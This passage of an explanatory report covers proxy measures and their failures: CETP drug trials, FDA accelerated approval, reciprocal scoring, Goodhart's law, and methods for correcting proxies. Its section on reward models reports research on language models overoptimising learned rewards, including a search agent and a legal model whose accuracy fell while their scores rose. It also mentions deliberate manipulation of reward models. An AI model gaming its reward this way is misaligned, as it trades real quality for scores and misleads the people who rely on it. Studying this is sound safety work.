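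### Three more drugs that block CETP

Other companies had similar drugs, so large trials compared four members of the same class with placebo. The table uses figures from Armitage and colleagues. Apolipoprotein B is a protein in LDL and other harmful particles.

| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | Apolipoprotein B | Major events, drug | Major events, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −15% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
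| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | 10.8% | 11.8% |

The other three drugs raised blood pressure by only about 1 mm Hg, and the excess of major events seen with torcetrapib was not seen in any of their trials. This makes blocking CETP a less likely cause of that excess. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the first three failures to the individual drugs and argues that blocking CETP helps by lowering apolipoprotein B.

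HDL did badly as a proxy. Evacetrapib raised it by about 60 mg/dl. Across people, a difference that large would go with roughly a 60% lower risk of coronary disease. But in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found almost identical event rates with the drug and with placebo. In a Chinese study of more than 150,000 people, variants of the CETP gene that raised HDL without lowering LDL also had no detectable effect on major events.

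LDL was a better proxy, once researchers measured it properly. The usual formula for LDL cholesterol can mislead when patients take drugs that block CETP, because it assumes that another blood fat, triglyceride, sits in one kind of particle, and these drugs change which particles carry it. Direct tests can mislead as well. For anacetrapib, a direct test showed a fall of 26 mg/dl, while a more accurate method, used in some of the patients, showed a fall of 11 mg/dl. The statin rule turns those figures into predicted reductions in major events of 17% and 8%. The actual reduction was 9%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 15%. The relation between LDL and heart disease had carried over from statins to the new class, although the usual way of measuring LDL was no longer reliable.

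LDL lowering has also succeeded in trials of other non-statin drugs, but niacin is an exception. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes two trials in which adding niacin to a statin improved cholesterol levels but did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths. It suggests that niacin's other effects may have cancelled the benefit.

Researchers can at least learn from a known failure what to look for. Before the main anacetrapib trial, the drug's developers followed 1,623 patients to rule out a 25% rise in cardiovascular events like torcetrapib's. The earlier trial also found no effect on blood pressure. But anacetrapib turned out to build up in body fat, traces remained in the blood years after patients stopped taking it, and its manufacturer never sought approval.

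### Approval before proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic, and can grant it to breast cancer drugs on the basis of complete response. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious illness, offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments, and improve a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Further trials must then confirm that benefit.

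In the AIDS trials that Fleming and DeMets collected, approving every treatment that raised the CD4 cell count would have let through seven that worked and six that did not.

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm patients would suffer while waiting. Suppose all 13 treatments reach equal numbers of patients while the confirming trials run, and each of the seven good ones prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients in that time. Early access then saves lives overall unless the other six cause an average of more than 5.8 deaths per 100. People dying of AIDS with no other treatment could reasonably take that risk. It was much harder to justify for the heart attack survivors in the arrhythmia trial, who had few or no symptoms.

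Regulators now act early in many cases that lack the original justification for doing so. Weir and Taylor report that 43 of the 59 drugs the FDA licensed in 2018 had some form of expedited approval, and that many were for conditions such as gout and high blood pressure, which were not immediately life-threatening or already had treatments. Between 1992 and 2019, the FDA approved cancer drugs based on proxies 194 times. Of those approvals, 89 were accelerated and 105 went through the regular process.

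The FDA often accepted these cancer proxies without the kind of evidence described in this report's section on past trials. For 61% of the approvals, there was no documented correlation between the proxy and survival, and for another 16% the correlation was 0.7 or lower. Only 5% had a correlation of at least 0.85, and most of the rest had mixed results. A missing correlation may only mean that nobody has done the study, so these figures don't show how many of the drugs failed to help patients.

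Weir and Taylor want regulators to reserve expedited approval for severe conditions with few treatments, rely on validated proxies, and withdraw drugs that fail their confirmatory trials. Requiring a validated proxy would have excluded many early AIDS drugs, and even a validated proxy can fail in a new class of drugs.

*A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (2024) includes a correction factor for how much untreated patients with the same proxy value differ between the earlier study and the new trial. An agency can use this factor to work out how wrong the assumption of comparability would have to be for the benefit to disappear. For example, if the invented arrhythmia drug had a toxic effect of 1 percentage point, it would still reduce deaths as long as arrhythmia added more than 3.3 points to the risk of death, compared with 8 points in the original patients. The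 roadmap also requires that every combination of proxy value and patient characteristics in the new trial could have occurred in the earlier study. A drug that pushes the proxy far beyond its usual range would fail this requirement.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Some forecasts can't be checked against an outcome in the way that a drug company can eventually count deaths. Someone who asks how many people pandemics will kill in the next century can't expect to see the answer, and nobody will ever observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes judging such forecasts by how well they predict other people's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median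 forecast.

The danger is that everyone agrees on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, the others have to do it too to match that person. This assumes that people who work hard expect each other to reach the same answer. To prevent cheating, the organiser also has to stop friends in different groups from coordinating.

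In June 2021 they tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In the control group, accuracy made no difference to the prizes. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so a lower number is better:

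| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did better than no reward on both measures. It was about as good as ordinary scoring for central forecasts but slightly worse for the full range, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Even for central forecasts, the test could have missed a real loss. Ordinary scoring was ahead by 0.06 in mean scores, the less favourable comparison, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.19. The upper end of that interval is about as large as ordinary scoring's whole advantage over no reward, which was 0.18.

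The test also had an advantage that distant questions lack. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes, so the people who tried to match them were aiming at forecasts tied directly to what happened. When two groups forecast the distant future, each tries to match the other, and neither will be scored against the actual outcome.

That matters most if the groups share a bias. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, each forecaster receives a separate clue, which is right on average and becomes more precise with effort. If all the clues are off by the same amount, adding forecasters cannot remove the error, just as adding projects could not correct the fund's misplaced line. Larger prizes don't help either, because they only make each clue more precise. The forecasters don't lose points for the bias, because the people they are trying to match share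 it.

Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters' strong track records to make a shared bias less likely, which makes short-run accuracy a proxy for long-run accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament depends on the same proxy when it compares accurate forecasters' views on threats to humanity with those of experts. People who are good at forecasting next month's oil price may be careful with evidence in general, which should help with any question. But next month usually resembles this month, so a forecaster can do well by knowing how often things change. That skill may help little with forecasts over fifty years, when the main question is whether something unprecedented happens.

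Researchers can test part of this assumption by treating each time span as a class. They can check whether people who are accurate over a month are also accurate over a year, and whether those who are accurate over a year are also accurate over five. If the relation held at every step, that would be some reason to trust it over slightly longer spans. If experts and accurate forecasters did equally well on the near-term questions, their scores would give no reason to prefer either group's view on the distant ones.

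Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for these questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), but acknowledge that good proxies for long-run outcomes are "elusive". They argue the method would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only for planning one to five years ahead.

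## What happens when the proxy is used to choose or to reward?

A proxy can mislead even in familiar cases once someone uses it to choose or reward. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call this *Goodhart's law* and often quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

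Both versions make failure sound inevitable. In practice it depends on the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly someone chooses, rewards or alters cases according to their proxy value, and on what kind of errors the proxy makes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
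- *Extremal*: selection reaches a range where the old relation no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
- *Causal*: the evaluator's own action breaks the link between proxy and target. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the average without teaching anyone anything.
- *Adversarial*: people with other goals exploit the proxy. When colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018).

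Regressional and extremal effects can occur when an evaluator only picks from existing cases. Causal effects require an intervention, such as sending users a notification every seven days to raise 7-day engagement. Adversarial effects require other people who respond to the measure.

### The best of 100 cases

Suppose the invented fund can back one of 100 new projects and picks the one with the highest return. If returns are normally distributed, the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Return and jobs have a correlation of 0.60, so the chosen project should be 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, standard deviations above average on jobs.

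The project the fund chooses returns about 17.7% and should create 79 jobs. A random choice would create 50 on average, and a fund that could see the job figures in advance would get 99. Choosing by the proxy therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain over a random choice, with only about a 4% chance that the chosen project creates fewer jobs than average.

But the return makes the project look more exceptional than it is, by one standard deviation, or about 19 jobs. The overstatement is larger if the proxy is a forecast of jobs. Suppose an analyst's forecast equals the true number of jobs plus random error and, like the return, has a correlation of 0.60 with that number. The project with the highest of 100 forecasts will look 81 jobs better than average but turn out to be 29 better.

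The fund can avoid this mistake by using the regression line, which already predicts 79 jobs from a return of 17.7%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat for this reason. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. The doubt seems fair, because the relationship between return and jobs has not collapsed in this example, and the same line describes it before and after the choice.

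### Why the largest errors matter most

The calculation assumed that huge errors practically never happen. Suppose instead that one return in 1,000 contains a typing error that adds anywhere from 50 to 5,000 percentage points, and that these errors are unrelated to jobs. If any project on offer has one, the fund will pick the project with the largest error, and that project will be average for jobs.

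| Projects to choose from | Chance of at least one typing error | Expected jobs without typing errors | Expected jobs with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 68 | 68 |
| 100 | 10% | 79 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 88 | 64 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 95 | 50 |

With typing errors, having more projects to choose from helps the fund at first, then hurts it, and in the end the fund does no better than if it had chosen at random. The fund probably could not have seen this coming from past data, because 90% of samples of 100 projects contain no typing errors and would show a correlation of around 0.60.

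A distribution is *light-tailed* if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and *heavy-tailed* if they stay common enough for a single one to outweigh everything else. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the target plus an independent error and examines what happens when only cases with a proxy above a threshold are kept, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target among the remaining cases keeps rising. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target falls back to the average across all cases.

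This happens because the tails of the target and error distributions determine what most likely produced an extreme reading. If target and error follow the same normal distribution, a reading of 10 probably consists of about 5 from each, since two large values are more likely than one very large one. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is an error of about 10 and an ordinary target value.

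In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which extreme optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. The typing errors make extreme selection useless, but it would be harmful if the enormous returns came instead from fraudulent projects that create no jobs.

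### Reward models

Developers of language models have studied this problem in detail because they routinely optimise against a proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the proxy score rises. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and by *best-of-n sampling*,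 which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with a quantity called *KL divergence*, and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so taking the best of 100 gives 3.6 and d is 1.9. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

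reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

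Random error like that in the best-of-100 example can't explain the fall, because it shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and his colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep a model close to the original, worked no better than stopping early, although this result may depend on the settings.

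The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, and a gold model in place of a person. It left out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want, as well as deliberate manipulation of the reward model, which the researchers thought their models were too weak to attempt.

Later work has confirmed that true reward can fall while the proxy rises, but has not shown that it always does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that under best-of-n sampling the true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing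 Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a faulty proxy does no harm if it overstates the value of every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers perfectly.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores were consistent with light tails, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. Light tails only guarantee that harder optimisation keeps helping if errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are.

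Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how much the number of labelled comparisons matters. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true reward can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true reward, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond some point, then, more optimisation doesn't help without more data, and more data helps very slowly. In their experiments, the peak gain rose in line with √(ln M). If the two are proportional, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only 40%. They compare the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using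 noisy feedback, much like the fund's choice among 100 projects. Their limit explains why gains level off, but not why true reward would fall.

Developers can also collect fresh human labels and retrain the reward model as they go. Gao and his colleagues calculated that doing this in k rounds should add βd × ln k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd but the fifth adds only 0.22βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations and found that it helped, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and retraining never eliminated overoptimisation.

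Two recent training runs used questions with checkable answers instead of a gold model. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent earned points for searching, citing sources and formatting its answers, as well as for being right. Its reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose answers grew by an average of 86 words during training and gained citations and legal jargon. Of its answers to 320 held-out questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right.

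### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that separates such cases from merely disappointing results. The definition starts from a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving such as normal human driving. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that this policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

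One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and her colleagues prove a lower limit on the true result:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

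Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions. For the fund, the reference policy is choosing a project at random, and choosing the best of n gives a χ² of n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With a correlation of 0.60, the results are:

| Choice | Gain in return | Expected gain in jobs if the line holds | Guaranteed gain in jobs |
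|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Best of 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | −0.19 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | −5.18 |

The guarantee is positive only when the fund chooses the best of 7 or fewer. For the best of 100, it is so weak that it rules out only catastrophic results. The choice may still be good, but a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a relation that bends sharply downwards among the highest returns, so the fund needs separate evidence that the relation stays linear there.

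In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the original guarantee weak and derive a tighter one. For the best of 100, the new guarantee improves the worst case from −5.2 to −3.7, but like the original, it is positive only up to the best of 7. Neither guarantee covers situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

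Laidlaw and colleagues also turned their formula into a training penalty for moving too far from the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, normal driving scored −2,280 and training on speed alone scored −57,380. Adding the penalty brought the score to −1,150, not far from the −930 for training on commute times directly. However, the −1,150 comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an evaluator with only a proxy couldn't identify. The strength their theory recommends depends on r, and estimating r also requires measuring some true outcomes.

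### Keeping a proxy useful under pressure

An evaluator can often keep most of the benefit of a proxy by selecting less aggressively. When the fund chooses among 1,000 projects and some returns contain typing errors, it expects 64 jobs if it takes the project with the highest return. If it picks at random from the top 20, it expects about 77, because it picks a project with a typing error only about 5% of the time. For language models, Khalaf and colleagues recommend a similar method that makes high-scoring answers more likely without always choosing the top one. Capping the proxy also limits the effect of a single error. If the fund counts every return above 20% as 20% and breaks ties at random, it expects about 69 jobs instead of 50 when choosing among 10,000 projects.

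Hiding the measure helps when people would otherwise exploit it, as the rat catchers did. It does not fix random errors or a relation between proxy and outcome that changes at the extremes. A measure that determines pay is also hard to keep secret, since project managers can see who gets the bonuses. Choosing among several measures without announcing which one will be used makes it harder for people to prepare.

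Combining several proxies helps if their errors differ. Suppose the fund averages four proxies on the same scale, each with a correlation of 0.60 with jobs. If their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.83 with jobs, and the top scorer of 100 should be 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on jobs, compared with 1.5 for a single proxy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, those figures fall to 0.69 and 1.7. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation, though the title of one of those papers says that they do not eliminate it.

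None of these precautions shows whether the proxy is still working. To find out, someone has to audit the target itself in a sample of cases while selection is under way. The sample need not be large. Less than a tenth of the way through the legal model's training, the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28 while the proxy reward was rising. An audit that records only overall success can still miss a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose task success rose during training while one kind of failure became more common.

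## Can a weak proxy be repaired?

In the invented fund, averaging four proxies with independent errors raised the correlation with jobs from 0.60 to 0.83. An evaluator can often improve on a plain average by giving more weight to the measures that predict the target best. If measuring the target in every case is too expensive, she can measure it in a small random sample and use the results to correct the proxy.

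### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early measures into a single forecast of a late outcome. Their method needs an experiment that has recorded the early measures but not yet the target, and an older dataset that has both. The older dataset doesn't need to show who received the treatment. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. In the older data, fit a regression that predicts the target from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
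2. Use that regression to predict the target for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

Suppose that in the fund's older projects, the number of jobs after ten years rises by 2 for each point of first-year return and by 0.5 for each early hire. If a new change raises the first-year return by 1 point and early hires by 6, its predicted effect is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 jobs.

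The forecast is right on average under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, at least among people with the same background. The early measures must together meet the surrogacy condition, and the older data must be comparable with the experiment. The two datasets alone aren't enough to check these assumptions, because nobody in them has both treatment and target recorded.

Using several measures makes the surrogacy condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of schooling that raises wages through mathematical, language and social skills. A mathematics test alone would miss two of these three paths. A company that records time spent on its website as well as clicks is less likely to be fooled by a clickbait advertisement. Adding measures doesn't help if none of them covers a path.

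### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 outside it. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

To see whether they could have forecast this, they set aside Riverside's later results. They fitted the regression to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using the record of who had been in the programme there. The table compares the resulting forecasts with the programme's effect on employment up to that date, in percentage points:

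| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) |

With a year and a half of data, the index predicted the nine-year effect to within 0.3 points. The effect over that first year and a half was nearly twice as large, because the programme helped most at the start. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter. The actual nine-year gain was $249 a quarter, compared with $327 over the first year and a half.

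The index also had half the standard error of the nine-year estimate, because it leaves out later ups and downs in employment that early results don't predict. But a standard error measures only chance error, not error from a false assumption. With one quarter of data, the index was off by more than 5 points, though its standard error was only 0.3.

Athey and colleagues had the nine-year outcomes, so they could test two of the assumptions directly. Among people with the same results in the first quarter, those in the programme had an employment rate 5.2 points higher than the others, so the surrogacy condition clearly failed. Among people with the same results over the first six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

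Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early results, and this gap was three times its standard error. The gap would bias the estimated effect if it grew with early employment, but a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the control group from the treated group.

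The forecast is precise mostly because of its assumptions. Without the surrogacy condition, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range is from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

Someone making the decision in the 1980s also couldn't have known that six quarters would be enough and three too few. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library that records, for each type of programme, the smallest set of early measures that matched the long-term result. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) treats the index as another candidate proxy and tests it across many trials before anyone relies on it.

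### Two weeks or two months at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple index, built only from early readings of the target itself, on far more cases. The 200 experiments compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. They counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

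As mentioned earlier, the launch decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% also passed the two-month test. The index found 65% of the versions that passed it. Together, these percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Passes at two months | Does not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 62 | 17 | 79 |
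| Index says don't launch | 33 | 888 | 921 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a company that never launched anything would agree with the two-month test about 90% of the time. A company following the index would have missed a third of the versions worth launching, and about a fifth of its launches would have had no clear benefit at two months. It would never have launched a version that the two-month test found significantly harmful. The comparison was fairly easy, since the 63-day outcome includes the 14 days used to predict it. The two-month measurement is also noisy, so some of the 50 disagreements may be due to errors in that measurement.

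Zhang and colleagues argue that faster experiments make up for the missed launches. At 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good versions, but two-week experiments could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra experiments cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, early readings of the target can be poor proxies when a product is new or a change is radical. They can also mislead when a company gains revenue now at the expense of engagement. Some targets have no early reading, so the company has to combine other measures. For example, a two-week experiment can't measure the share of users who are active in a month.

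### Why the best weights depend on the experiment's size

The surrogate index gets its weights from how the measures vary across people. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* gets them from past experiments, and shows that the best weights change with the number of users in the new one. The paper's measure of quality, the correlation between measured proxy effects and true target effects, works out as:

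quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true proxy effects)

The noise variance is the variance of the chance error in the measured effect on the proxy, and it halves when the number of users doubles.

Suppose that metric A's true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with the target's, but with a million users, A's noise variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects. Metric B's true effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the target's, but its noise variance is half the variance of its true effects. The true effects of A and B have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and the noise in A is independent of the noise in B.

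| Users | Quality of A | Quality of B | Best weight on A | Quality of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.27 | 0.41 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.49 | 52% | 0.68 |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 0.50 | 73% | 0.80 |

In the smallest experiment, most of the measured change in A is chance, so A is the worse guide even though it is more closely related to the target. The method uses the same mathematics as an investor who wants a high return for a given risk. It avoids giving high weights to two proxies that provide mostly the same information, as the investor avoids putting too much money into two shares that rise and fall together.

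The Google researchers tried this on 307 experiments with three metrics, and scored each set of weights on experiments they had not used to choose it. Weights adapted to each experiment's size had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single metric. The adapted weights also did better on the score that the fixed weights had been chosen to maximise, with 0.67 against 0.61. These gains are modest and depend on new experiments resembling old ones. Netflix checked its own combined metric on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the tests it planned to run, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

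### Correcting the proxy with a few true outcomes

No set of weights can remove an error that all the early measures share. To find that error, someone has to measure the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of true outcomes with a large number of proxy values. For an average, the estimate is:

average proxy value + average of (true outcome − proxy value) in the sample

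If the proxy is 10 points too high for everyone, the first average is 10 points too high and the second is 10 points too low, so the errors cancel. The estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, as long as the sample is random.

A bad proxy can still make the estimate less precise than the true outcomes alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out, because subtracting it adds noise. The solution is to multiply the proxy by a number λ:

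estimate = λ × average proxy value + average of (true outcome − λ × proxy value) in the sample

If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the proxy. If λ is 1, it is the original version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of the true outcomes alone. With n true outcomes and N proxy values from separate cases, the variance is:

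λ² × variance of proxy ÷ N + variance of (true outcome − λ × proxy) ÷ n

If the proxy and the target have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of r, the best λ is rN/(N + n). The variance is then:

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

Suppose an evaluator has 50 true outcomes and 5,000 proxy values. The proxy's correlation with the outcome is 0.8, and the outcome's standard deviation is 1. The 50 outcomes alone give a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.141. Adding the proxy values reduces the variance to 0.02 × (1 − 0.64 × 0.990), or 0.0073, and the standard error to 0.086. Without the proxy, the evaluator would need about 136 true outcomes to do as well.

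| Correlation | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent number of true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.123 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 0.091 | 0.086 | 136 |
| 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 470 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 adds only as much precision as five more true outcomes, and using it with λ = 1 makes the estimate worse. Collecting more proxy values hardly helps, because the standard error can't fall below the residual spread divided by √n, where n is the number of true outcomes. Even with unlimited proxy values and a correlation of 0.8, 50 true outcomes give no more precision than 139 would without the proxy.

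The average of the 5,000 proxy values has a standard error of 0.014, much smaller than 0.086. But this measures only how precisely the evaluator knows the average proxy value, which may be far from the average outcome.

The method also works for yes-or-no outcomes, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and an AI judge passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 66% overall. If the judge grades 5,000 answers and people check its grades on another 100, the corrected estimate is 60% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points. Using only the 100 human checks, the standard error would be 4.9 points. The correction applies only to the average and doesn't identify which of the 5,000 answers the judge got wrong.

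### When the sample is not random

Suppose a platform wants to know what share of its accounts belong to scammers. Users have flagged 5% of accounts, and 40% of those are scams, compared with 1% of the rest. The true share is therefore 2.95%. A classifier labels 30% of the flagged accounts and 5% of the others as scams, or 6.25% overall. The platform asks experts to check a sample and uses the original version of the correction:

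| Accounts that the experts check | Average correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (5% flagged) | −3.30 points | 2.95% |
| Review queue (80% flagged) | +7.20 points | 13.45% |

The classifier undercounts scams among flagged accounts and overcounts them among the others. The review queue consists mostly of flagged accounts, so a correction based on it moves the estimate in the wrong direction and leaves it less accurate than the uncorrected 6.25%. Checking more accounts from the queue would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

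The platform could reweight the queue so that flagged accounts count for 5% of the total. But if the experts check 100 accounts, the 20 unflagged ones would carry 95% of the weight, and the sample would be only as informative as about 22 equally weighted accounts. Reweighting also works only if unflagged accounts in the queue resemble those outside it.

In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe this problem on a messaging platform at Meta. They altered their figures to protect confidential data but say the relative sizes are still right. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, drawn from a queue that over-represented flagged content. Scams made up 31.9% of the reviewed accounts, but 3.0% after reweighting. One proxy gave a share of 13.9%, and the correction lowered it only to 10.7%. The reweighted figure was also uncertain, because a small part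 of the sample carried most of the weight.

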